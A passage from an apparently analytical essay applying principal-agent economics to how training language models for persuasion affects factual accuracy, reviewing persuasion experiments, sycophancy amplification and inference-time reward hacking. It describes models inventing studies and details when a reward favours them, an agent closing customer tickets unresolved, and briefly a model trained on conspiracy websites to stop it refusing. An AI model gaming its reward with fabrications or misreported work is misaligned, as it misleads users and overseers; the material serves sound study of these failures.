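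The researchers attribute the levelling off to the KL penalty, but their evidence is weak. Quality fell from its peak by 0 to 0.10 standard deviations, and in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty it fell by 0.067, which is within that range. Their measure of overall quality could also miss a change in accuracy, which they tested separately.

### An agent with no interests of its own

One objection is that a machine has no reason to shirk. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, whereas designers can in principle choose an AI agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly note that an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so the two should share the same goal. They reply that the system's behaviour follows the reward as written, which may differ from what the designer wanted. *Data Governance for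 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them without resolving them.

The objection rules out laziness as an explanation, but the multitask problem can arise without it, as long as the reward omits something and the two tasks share a limited resource. In Wang and Huang's model, effort on persuasion uses up resources that could have gone toward accuracy. The argument also doesn't require a risk-averse agent.

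Wages have no close counterpart either. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) suggests that computing power could serve as a wage if an AI system wanted it for its own purposes. An account of ordinary training doesn't need this assumption, because the model has no chance to turn down the job.

Carlier and Davidson raise two more serious difficulties. Most principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but a developer may not foresee that a language model will invent studies. The developer then can't choose the best reward, because it doesn't know how much the reward will reduce accuracy. They also warn that the conclusions of principal-agent models depend heavily on detailed assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson replied that critics could say this of any theory. But the warning applies specifically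 to accuracy, because the effect of rewarding persuasion depends on whether persuasion and accuracy are substitutes or complements.

### Whether a model optimizes anything

The theory also assumes that the agent chooses the efforts that serve it best. Wang and Huang require only that a model behave as if it were maximizing some objective of the right form, not that it literally choose its efforts this way. They propose testing this by varying the budget and how much of it each quality requires relative to the others, then checking whether the model's choices are consistent. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) goes further, arguing that the assumption often suits language models better than people, because developers explicitly train them to optimize objectives.

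The evidence about models' own choices is mixed. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which models chose among options much as standard economic theory predicts, but also work that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences. They conclude that even if AI agents are optimizers, we cannot be sure what they are optimizing.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter for a model trained on a persuasion signal. The training algorithm does the optimizing, so the finished model needs neither information about the reward nor a goal of obtaining it. In the factory experiment, by contrast, workers read a letter about the bonus and decided how to respond.

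An experiment in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) fits this account. Su ran two language models on 60 tasks with verifiable results, for 240 runs in all. Promising incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the models more computing resources where needed raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The experiment could have missed a small effect of the promises, but the added resources clearly mattered more.

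### What the scarce resource could be

**Tokens.** Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they can use extra tokens to reason before they answer. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat the number of tokens as effort. In their model, accuracy on a task rises with the number of tokens x according to

accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−kx))

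where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k sets how quickly it gets there. Suppose M is 80% and k is 1/500. Accuracy is then 51% with 500 tokens, 69% with 1,000, 76% with 1,500 and 78.5% with 2,000. Taking 500 tokens away costs 19 percentage points if the model had 1,000 to begin with, but only 2.5 if it had 2,000. A shortage of tokens therefore matters most when the model has few of them or the task is hard.

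Tokens are a natural budget, but training does not necessarily hold their number fixed. In one combination that Wang and colleagues tested, responses grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Also, the agent in Sreenivas and Larson's model is the person or firm that runs the language model and pays for the tokens, not the language model itself.

**Permitted KL distance.** Lambert describes much research on training as a study of how to spend a limited "KL budget". This budget gives the economic theory something close to a cost function. Suppose the base policy's replies to a prompt vary in persuasiveness and accuracy, that both are normally distributed, and that the correlation between them is ρ. Measure each in standard deviations. Shifting average persuasiveness by p and average accuracy by a then requires a KL divergence of at least

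½(p² − 2ρ·p·a + a²) / (1 − ρ²)

Apart from the scaling factor, this is the cost function from the earlier example of persuasion and accuracy, with −ρ in place of γ. If ρ is zero, making replies more persuasive with the least KL distance leaves accuracy unchanged. If ρ is −0.5, raising persuasiveness by one standard deviation with the least KL distance lowers accuracy by half a standard deviation, and keeping accuracy unchanged would require a larger KL distance. Whether the tasks are substitutes therefore depends on the replies the model already writes, and a limit on KL distance is not enough by itself to make accuracy fall.

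A developer who uses best-of-N sampling to select for persuasion gives up the accuracy it could have gained by selecting for accuracy instead. Likewise, a developer who uses all its human ratings to improve persuasion has none left to improve accuracy. Neither choice by itself makes answers less accurate than before.

A model has a fixed number of parameters, and training it to be more persuasive might damage the facts stored in them. Such damage should also appear in answers to plain factual questions, even when the model isn't trying to persuade anyone. Wang and colleagues asked their models 300 such questions before and after training. They also asked about 300 nonexistent things, including studies, laws, novels and towns, and counted how often the models invented details. The fourth column of the table shows the share of answered questions that the model got right.

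| Model and training | Correct | Unanswered | Correct among answered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 41% | 10% | 46% | 83% |
| Qwen, with Qwen-based reward model | 35% | 10% | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen, with Llama-based reward model | 21% | 67% | 64% | 17% |
| Llama, before | 35% | 21% | 44% | 95% |
| Llama, with Qwen-based reward model | 30% | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama, with Llama-based reward model | 2% | 98% | too few answers | 30% |

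With the Qwen-based reward model, both models gave fewer correct answers after training. The Llama model also answered more questions, but extra guessing alone would not have reduced the number it got right. Both models may have lost some stored knowledge, but the drops are small and could also be due to other changes in how the models answered. With the Llama-based reward model, the Qwen model answered far fewer questions but got a larger share of them right, perhaps because it answered mainly the easy ones.

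### When the accurate answer costs nothing

These resources matter only if accuracy uses them up. If a model can already produce the right year for the British net-zero law, writing 2019 takes no more tokens than writing 2017. Accuracy takes more resources when the model has to search for evidence, compare sources or work through a calculation. For example, finding a real study of heating bills may take several searches, while inventing one takes a sentence. If limited resources were the main cause of inaccuracy, errors should increase mostly on claims that need this kind of work, and giving the model more resources should reduce them.

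Work that the reward encourages may also improve accuracy. Wang and Huang acknowledge that reasoning can improve both coherence and accuracy, so effort on an evaluated quality can benefit an unevaluated one. They argue that some under-investment in the unevaluated quality remains as long as this overlap is imperfect.

The results on questions about non-existent things are harder to explain by effort. An accurate answer needs no research and very few words, because the model only has to say that it cannot verify the thing. Yet training with the Qwen-based reward model made the models invent details more often, raising the rate from 83% to 97% in one and from 95% to 100% in the other. On the untrained models' answers, this reward model had scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. The Llama-based reward model gave invented details no such advantage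 in the untrained Qwen model's answers, and training with it reduced the rates to 17% and 30%.

Neither reward model checked facts, so Wang and Huang's index would give accuracy the same value, 1 − λ, under both. The index cannot explain why the models invented details more often under one and less often under the other. Inventing details saved the models no effort, but it earned a higher score under the Qwen-based reward model.

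## Neglect, crowding out and rewarded inaccuracy

The claim that optimizing for persuasion degrades accuracy can mean three things. Let A0 be a model's accuracy before optimization, A1 its accuracy afterwards, and A* the accuracy the principal would get by rewarding accuracy at its full value.

Neglect means that A1 is below A* because nothing rewards accuracy. A1 may still equal or exceed A0. Wang and Huang's result on unevaluated qualities is about neglect because it compares the model with an ideal.

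Crowding out means that A1 is below A0 because persuasion uses up a resource that accuracy needs. A model arguing for net zero might spend its tokens on anecdotes and stop looking up figures. In this case, a false figure persuades no better than a true one, but it takes less work to produce.

Rewarded inaccuracy means that A1 is below A0 because false claims themselves score higher. An invented study in which heating bills halve may persuade readers more than a real one in which bills fall by 3%. The model then learns to cite the invented study even if it could cite the real one just as easily.

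Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a human case of rewarded inaccuracy. Salespeople at Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had deceived customers by overstating the customers' use of the service. If they did, the inaccuracy gained them sales but saved them no time, since the true figure would have been just as quick to quote.

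### Telling them apart

To detect neglect, researchers would have to train a second model that is also rewarded for accuracy and see whether it is more accurate than the first. Comparing the first model's accuracy before and after training cannot detect neglect.

If accuracy has fallen, researchers can test for rewarded inaccuracy by replacing a false claim in a message with a true one of similar length and style. They leave the rest of the message unchanged and score both versions. If the true version scores lower, the signal rewards the falsehood. To test for crowding out, they can give the model more tokens or a search tool and see whether accuracy recovers. Both causes may be present, in which case accuracy would recover only partly.

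Sometimes a persuasive feature merely tends to come with errors. Suppose precise numbers persuade readers whether or not they are right, and the model often gets them wrong. Correcting a wrong number would leave the score unchanged. This is crowding out, with KL distance as the shared resource, because the model would have to move further from its base policy to use more numbers and keep them accurate.

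Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked for links between strategies and persuasion in 8,800 simulated trials based on 100 historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model, the prosecutor, was given a fixed list of evidence and tried to persuade another, the juror, to convict. A judge model recorded which of 42 persuasion strategies the prosecutor used. Because some cases are easier to win, and some prompts and models are more persuasive overall, the researchers removed the average effects of the case and the setup from both the juror's final belief and the use of each strategy, then correlated what remained.

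False information (here, evidence not on the list), misrepresenting the real evidence and pressing the juror to change their mind had some of the strongest positive correlations with the juror's belief in guilt. Some honest strategies, including appeals to logic, also had positive correlations. The result suggests that inaccuracy was rewarded, but swapping single claims would provide stronger evidence. A prosecutor who invented evidence may also have argued more forcefully in other ways, and the adjustment does not remove that difference.

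### Baker's distorted performance measure

A model by the economist George Baker shows how a reward can reduce accuracy without any shared resource. In the version that Gibbons sets out, the agent chooses two actions, a1 and a2. Leaving out random noise, the principal receives

value = f·a = f1a1 + f2a2

but can only reward a different quantity,

measure = g·a = g1a1 + g2a2

The agent earns b for each unit of the measure and bears a cost of ½a1² + ½a2². Neither action affects the marginal cost of the other, so the two do not compete for the agent's attention. The agent does not mind risk, and maximizes b(g1a1 + g2a2) minus the cost by choosing

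a1 = b·g1 and a2 = b·g2

The joint surplus is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g| is the length of the vector g. It is largest when

b* = (f·g)/|g|² = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. The ratio |f|/|g| corrects for scale. If the measure responds much more strongly to the agent's actions than the value does, each unit of it deserves a smaller reward. The factor cos θ expresses alignment. It is 1 when f and g point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case any reward on the measure is wasted.

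For a language model, a1 is the change in how vividly it writes and a2 is the change in its accuracy, both relative to the base policy. A negative a2 means accuracy has fallen. The cost function is the KL distance needed to shift two uncorrelated, normally distributed features of the replies by a1 and a2 standard deviations.

Since a2 = b·g2, the sign of g2 determines what happens to accuracy. In the case of neglect, g2 is zero and accuracy stays at its starting level even though the principal values it. If g2 is negative, accuracy falls, and it falls further as the reward b grows.

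Suppose the principal values vividness and accuracy equally, so f = (1, 1), but readers respond to vividness and slightly prefer falsehoods, so g = (1, −0.5). A reward of b = 1 increases vividness by 1 and reduces accuracy by 0.5. This produces a value of 0.5 at a cost of 0.625, so the principal and agent together would be better off with no reward. The best reward is 0.4, which still reduces accuracy by 0.2. If readers preferred falsehoods as strongly as they like vividness, so that g = (1, −1), the best reward would be zero.

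A shared resource adds the term γ·a1·a2 to the cost, as in the earlier example of persuasion and accuracy. The change in accuracy is then

a2 = b(g2 − γ·g1) / (1 − γ²)

When γ is positive, the term −γ·g1 is the effect of crowding out. When g2 is negative, the measure rewards inaccuracy. Optimizing a measure that rewards accuracy slightly can still reduce accuracy, if g2 is positive but smaller than γ·g1.

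Baker's formula assumes that the reward is the agent's only incentive. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) find in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* that when workers also think about their careers and future targets, it may be best to reward a more distorted measure more strongly. A model in ordinary training has no career to consider, so Baker's formula is the closer analogy.

Gibbons also warns that a measure can correlate closely with value and still be a poor thing to reward. A division's earnings and its firm's share price both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings encourages them to ignore the long run. A correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy could mislead in a similar way. If a model is both more accurate and more persuasive on familiar topics, the two will correlate across topics, even if false replies persuade better than true ones on every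 topic. Optimization makes some replies to a prompt more likely and others less likely, so its effect on accuracy depends on how persuasiveness and accuracy are related among replies to the same prompt.

### The covariance condition

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work directly from the optimized policy to derive the condition under which a trait becomes more common. They study agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics holds for any trait of a reply, including falsehood.

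As before, the ideal optimized policy multiplies the base probability of each reply by exp(reward/β). It is convenient to write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means more pressure. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for this quantity.) If reply y has base probability π0(y) and reward r(y), its new probability is

πt(y) = π0(y)·exp(t·r(y)) / Z

The normalizer Z is the average of exp(t·r) over the base policy's replies, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

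Let h(y) be 1 if reply y is false and 0 if it is true, and let E0 stand for an average over the base policy's replies. The share of false replies is E0[h] before optimization and E0[h·exp(t·r)]/Z afterwards. Because Z = E0[exp(t·r)], the difference is

change = (E0[h·exp(t·r)] − E0[h]·E0[exp(t·r)]) / Z = Cov0(h, exp(t·r)) / Z

The false share therefore rises exactly when falsehood has a positive covariance, under the base policy, with the weight exp(t·r). If q is the false share under the base policy, the same result becomes

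change = q(1 − q)(m_false − m_true) / Z

where m_false and m_true are the average weights of the false and true replies.

When t is small, exp(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r and Z is close to 1, which gives

change ≈ t·q(1 − q)·(average reward of false replies − average reward of true replies)

Under weak pressure, then, only the two average rewards matter.

Best-of-N has its own version. Let U(y) be the share of the base policy's replies that score no higher than y. A draft wins if the other N − 1 drafts all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^(N−1) if no two drafts tie. Since any of the N drafts could be the winner, best-of-N multiplies the base probability of y by N·U(y)^(N−1), and

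change = N·Cov0(h, U^(N−1))

This describes best-of-N exactly, whereas reinforcement learning only approximates the ideal policy.

Suppose false replies score 1, true replies score 0, and 20% of the base policy's replies are false. At t = 1, each false reply gets a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each true reply gets a weight of 1. Out of 100 replies, the 20 false ones have a total weight of 54.4 and the 80 true ones have 80, so the false share becomes 54.4/134.4, or 40%. The table also covers stronger pressure, a model that starts with 1% false replies, and best-of-12 with ties broken at random.

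| False replies before | t = 1 | t = 2 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 11% |

### Why a model that is sure of the facts is protected

The reward favours false replies equally in both rows, but at t = 1 the share of false replies rises by only 1.7 percentage points for the model that starts at 1%, compared with 20 points for the model that starts at 20%. Most of the difference comes from the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.0099 when 1% of replies are false and 0.16 when 20% are. This kind of optimization shifts probability among replies the model already writes, so if a model almost always gives the true reply, there are few false replies to amplify.

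The protection weakens as pressure grows. Each unit increase in t multiplies the odds of a false reply by 2.72, whatever the starting odds, so a 1% share of false replies grows to 50% at t = 4.6.

It also depends on how the model responds to the actual prompt. Shapira and colleagues specify a model that is confident regardless of the user's stance. A model that gives the right date for the net-zero law when asked neutrally, but often agrees when the user suggests 2040, has a high q on prompts that suggest 2040. Knowledge offers even less protection in open-ended arguments, because no fact settles which study a persuasive message should cite. A model that knows the real studies well may still mention invented ones fairly often.

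### A test of the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on factual questions in which the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

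They then applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where correction had scored higher. The agreeing and correcting replies had come from different instructions, so some of the difference in scores may reflect tone. But the difference still predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another model's replies, which is the claim at issue.

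A reward that favours the truth on most prompts can still reduce average accuracy. The overall change is the average of the changes on individual prompts, and the factor q(1 − q), where q is the share of false replies, gives more weight to prompts on which the model is unsure. Under weak optimization pressure, a prompt with 50% false replies counts about five times as much as one with 5% for the same gap in reward.

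The condition also fits the earlier finding that models invented more details after training with a reward model that favoured invention.

### A signal unrelated to truth

In the purest case of neglect, reward is statistically independent of truth, so true and false replies have the same distribution of scores. The covariance between reward and truth is then zero at every level of optimization pressure, and accuracy does not change.

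Optimization can reduce accuracy even when reward and truth are uncorrelated. Suppose all true replies score 1, while half of the false ones score 0 and half score 2. The averages are equal, so weak pressure has almost no effect. But under stronger pressure, exponential weighting raises the share of replies that score 2 by more than it lowers the share of those that score 0. A false share of 20% rises to 28% at t = 1 and 48% at t = 2. Persuasion signals may well vary more among false replies than among true ones, because a writer who ignores the facts can make both duller and more striking claims than the facts allow.

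Other theorists treat the signal as the true goal plus an error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing the signal is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a related result for training with a KL penalty. If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are not exponentially rare, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the base policy and being no more useful. It only has to produce an occasional reply with an enormous error, which adds little KL divergence. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty lets usefulness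 grow without limit. The two reward models examined in the paper appeared light-tailed. A belief shift measured from 0 to 100 has a maximum, which rules out the heavy-tailed problem, but a signal such as sales may have no practical limit.

The covariance formula also limits how far accuracy can fall. If the signal is accuracy plus an error that is independent of accuracy, more accurate replies tend to get higher weights, so the covariance between accuracy and the weight cannot be negative. Accuracy may rise and then fall back, but it cannot end below its starting level. It can fall below that level only if the error depends on accuracy, as when readers overrate false claims because they are striking. In the model in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), such dependence makes over-optimization harmful rather than merely useless when the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is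 light-tailed. If both are light-tailed, the effect in that model is benign.

### A signal that favours truth except at the extreme

Under strong pressure, the exponential weight depends mostly on the highest-scoring replies, even if they are rare, so the direction of change can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which replies with a bad trait score higher on average, but a few good replies score very high. Strong pressure then eventually reduces the bad trait.

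Under the same arithmetic, false replies can become more common even when they score far lower on average. Suppose 20% of replies are false and all true replies score 1. Of the false replies, 99% score 0 and 1% are sensational and score 5, for an average of 0.05. The false share falls to 14% at t = 0.5, then rises to 19% at t = 1 and 88% at t = 2.

Best-of-N shows a similar reversal in this example. With 12 drafts, only 2.4% of the chosen replies are false, because the 12 nearly always include a true draft and rarely include a sensational falsehood. With 512 drafts, 64% are false. Someone who tested the signal with 12 drafts would conclude that it improved accuracy.

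Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed a decline of this kind in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They used a public reward model to choose among a small Llama model's answers to problems with known solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

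They also trained a small network on ordinary answers and used its prediction error to measure how unusual a new answer was. Choosing the least unusual of 512 answers, ignoring the reward, gave 80.3% accuracy on GSM8K and 22.1% on the harder problems. This supports the view that the losses came from unusual answers that the reward model overrated. The experiment demonstrates the reversal, but the reward model's scores did not measure persuasion, so it does not show how often a persuasion signal would cause one.

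*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares such declines in true quality to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. The paper lists four ways true quality may change as optimization pressure grows: it may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start.

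Their theorem allows at most one change of direction, but only if quality varies fairly simply with the reward. Suppose the only true replies are those between the 50th and 80th percentiles of reward and those in the top 0.1%. Accuracy is then 30% with one draft, 39% with three, 3% with 20 and 99% with 5,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that a decline or an improvement in accuracy will continue.

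### An audience that can check

If a program can verify every answer, a correct answer can always earn the higher reward, and optimization makes accurate answers more common. If the reward still favours errors, Shapira and colleagues regard this as a mistake in specifying the verifier.

Human readers can have the same effect if they notice falsehoods and penalize them. Suppose true replies score 0 and false replies score −1 because readers always spot them. If 20% of replies are false at the start, the share falls to 8% at t = 1. In Baker's terms, the readers' reactions make g2 positive.

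Readers rarely spot every false reply, though. Suppose 90% of false replies are easy to spot and score −1, while the other 10% are subtle and score 1. False replies still score well below true ones on average, and at t = 1 the false share falls from 20% to 13%. The share then rises to 18% at t = 2 and 34% at t = 3, when 98% of the false replies are subtle ones.

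## More claims, fewer of them true

The main test on people is a set of three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants, counting people again each time they joined. The researchers assigned models, prompts and reward-model filtering at random. The roughly 91,000 persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants had little chance to check what a model told them. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained.

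### Filtering and fine-tuning

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive. The reward-model filter showed the participant the best of 12 drafts. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained Llama to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. They also applied the filter to commercial models from OpenAI and, in the third experiment, xAI. The table shows the change each method made, with "n.s." for differences that were not statistically significant.

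| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12, Llama | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama | +0.26 (n.s.) | +0.42 | +4.89 |
| Best of 12, commercial | −0.08 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | −1.20 (n.s.) |
| Best of 20, commercial | +0.80 | +0.32 (n.s.) | −0.30 (n.s.) |

With Llama, the filter reduced accuracy by about one point for each point it added to persuasion. It increased persuasion less with the commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were similar and gave it less to choose from. The filter may still have reduced accuracy in the last row. A loss in the same proportion as Llama's would be about 0.8 points, which is within the 95% confidence interval (a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.5).

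Fine-tuning made Llama more accurate even though the researchers had chosen the training conversations only for their persuasiveness. A likely reason is that Llama was mostly imitating a more accurate model. GPT-4o had held most of the conversations eligible for the training set, and in the first experiment 85% of its claims were accurate, compared with 69% and 74% for the two Llama models.

Persuasion and accuracy also rose together with model size. Among models the researchers trained in the same way for ordinary conversation, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion and 5.0 more points of accuracy. Gains in persuasion therefore do not always come with losses in accuracy.

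### The information prompt

Each persuading model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and others recommended storytelling, appeals to the user's moral values, or listening before arguing. Another, the information prompt, told the model to lead with compelling evidence, favour information the user was unlikely to know, and cite specific studies. The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt.

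It also lowered accuracy. The table compares the other seven prompts with the information prompt in the third experiment.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accuracy | Persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

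To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal information would persuade best. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, against 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, against 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. (The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 22.1 claims and 29.7%.)

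Multiplying these figures gives about 6.8 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9. That is seven and a half times as many, although the share of claims that were false less than doubled. True claims also increased, from 4.7 to 15.8. These numbers are approximate because the accuracy averages did not give longer conversations more weight.

### Paid by the piece

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, and nobody scored whether the claim was true. This resembles piece-rate work, with claims as the items a worker is paid for and truth as the quality the employer does not inspect.

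The totals follow the pattern Hong and colleagues found in Chinese factories, where a bonus for output raised the defect rate but workers still made more sound items per hour. By the same rough multiplication, the information prompt raised the number of true claims per conversation from 7.4 to 17.3 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the number of false ones from 2.0 to 10.5. If the prompt simply added claims to those the model would have made anyway, only 54% of the additions were true, compared with 78% of the originals. The same calculation puts the true share of additions at 82% for the older GPT-4o, 66% for GPT-4.5 and 28% for Grok-3. The factory's defects stayed below 2%, so the extra output was almost certainly worth having, but a voter who hears ten more true claims and eight or nine more false ones may end up worse informed.

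The number of claims only partly explains persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion that their experimental conditions produced, and 75% among commercial models. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In the third experiment, a prompt based on social norms produced 12 claims per conversation but persuaded slightly less than the basic prompt, which produced four. Grok-3 made the most claims of any model but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5.

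The account only partly explains the reward model's effect on Llama. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the filter added 2.32. Participants also reported learning more from the filtered conversations, by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that each point on that scale is associated with 0.40 points of persuasion, so the increase would correspond to about 1.3 points. The filter seems to have favoured drafts that felt informative, a quality that the number of claims only partly measures.

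### By-product or cause

The false claims could have caused some of the persuasion, or they could have been a by-product of making many claims. The researchers report two results that support the by-product explanation.

Telling the larger Llama model to make up evidence lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information prompt. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance.

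This is a weak test because the instruction to fabricate changed the model's accuracy so little. About 27% of its claims were inaccurate when the researchers told it to fabricate, and about 25% when they did not. The information prompt produced about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so the difference comes to one extra false claim in every four or five conversations. The confidence interval for persuasion extends up to a gain of 0.28 points, which rules out the possibility that each extra false claim raised persuasion by more than about 1.2 points, four times what an average claim seemed to add. The test could have missed a smaller advantage for false claims. The two prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the deceptive prompt left out the advice to use analogies and anticipate misconceptions.

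The other result comes from a regression across all the experimental conditions that predicted average persuasion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If falsehoods persuaded better than truths, the coefficient on inaccurate claims should have been positive with the total held constant. None of the estimates of that coefficient was significantly positive. In the third experiment, the coefficients were +0.31 for total claims and −0.30 for inaccurate claims. Taken at face value, a true claim added 0.31 points and a false one added almost nothing.

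That reading overstates how much accuracy helps persuasion, because inaccuracy was not randomly assigned. Models that made more errors also differed in other ways that affected persuasion. In the opening conversations of the first experiment, which included some very small models, the coefficient for inaccurate claims was −3.45. A single false claim is unlikely to weaken an argument that much. More likely, the small models made frequent errors and also argued badly.

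Overall, the evidence favours crowding out over rewarded inaccuracy. The model may run out of relevant facts that it can state reliably. A model that has to make 28 claims about one policy soon uses up the best-known evidence and moves on to details that its training covered thinly. Letting models search for sources while they argue would test this explanation. If it is right, accuracy should recover without a fall in the number of claims.

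Accuracy was also neglected, though neglect alone cannot explain why it fell. The fine-tuning result suggests that Llama could have been more accurate without being less persuasive.

The argument that inaccuracy itself was not rewarded is weaker for the reward model. The less accurate drafts may have scored higher because they contained more claims, or because the errors themselves were appealing. Rescoring the drafts with the false claims corrected would show which explanation is right.

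### What each comparison isolates

Accuracy fell by 2 points under the reward model, by 16 when the newer GPT-4o received the information prompt, and by 12.5 between two versions of GPT-4o. These drops followed different kinds of change, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

Only the reward-model comparison varies optimization for persuasion while keeping the model and the mix of prompts the same. Because the researchers applied the filter at random, the fall in Llama's accuracy is an effect of selecting drafts for predicted persuasion. The fall was small, but it is the most direct evidence that such optimization reduces accuracy. The optimization was also mild, since the filter chose from only 12 drafts, all written under the same prompt, and could not replace a storytelling draft with one full of statistics. The researchers point out that a filter choosing across prompts would probably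 increase persuasion more. It might well reduce accuracy more too.

The information prompt was also assigned at random, so the instruction caused the 16-point fall. But the prompt involved no reward or training, and someone might tell a model to argue with facts for reasons unrelated to persuasion. The fall would be a result of optimization if a campaign tested several prompts and kept the one that moved voters most. Among the eight prompts here, that would have been the information prompt.

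The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is the hardest to interpret. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate. The researchers attribute this to changes in OpenAI's training, but the details are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a persuasion or approval signal played any part. The number of claims cannot fully explain the gap in accuracy either, because the older version was more accurate even when it made more claims. It made 10.9 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and 84% were accurate, while the newer version made 9.4 with the other prompts, and 78% were accurate.

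Comparisons between experiments are even less reliable. Without any filter, GPT-4.5's measured accuracy rose from 70% in the second experiment to 81% in the third, and the older GPT-4o's rose from 80% to 89%. Both experiments drew on the same 697 issues and took place within about two months. Whatever caused the shift, it is larger than the reward model's whole effect, so only differences within an experiment mean much.

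Two features of the scoring also affect the information-prompt result. In the third experiment, about a quarter of conversations under the other prompts had no checkable claims and so received no accuracy score. Almost none did under the information prompt, so the two groups of scored conversations are not quite alike. The information prompt also called for little-known facts, and the automatic checker may have missed the sources for some of them. These problems could account for part of a 16-point fall, but they are less likely to explain Grok-3's 28-point fall.

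### Later experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticizes earlier research as narrow because it mostly concerned public policy and used participants from the United States and the United Kingdom. It attributes the persuasion in the British experiments mainly to the "factual richness" of the replies. That phrase is misleading, because the experimenters counted checkable claims whether or not they were true.

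The information strategy has also proved persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared an AI system given this strategy with human persuaders. A sample of 132 online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the AI system moved it by 8.2 points more than they did. A four-round tournament over three weeks then sought out the most persuasive workers. The winners moved opinion by 7.2 points, which was 5.6 points less than the AI system.

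The results of training for persuasion vary more. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 835 people in the United States. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added 0.03, which was not significant. In the British experiments, selection by a reward model had a clear effect on persuasion, but fine-tuning did not. The results may differ because Dalmiere and colleagues had first trained their model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests, which left more for fine-tuning to improve.

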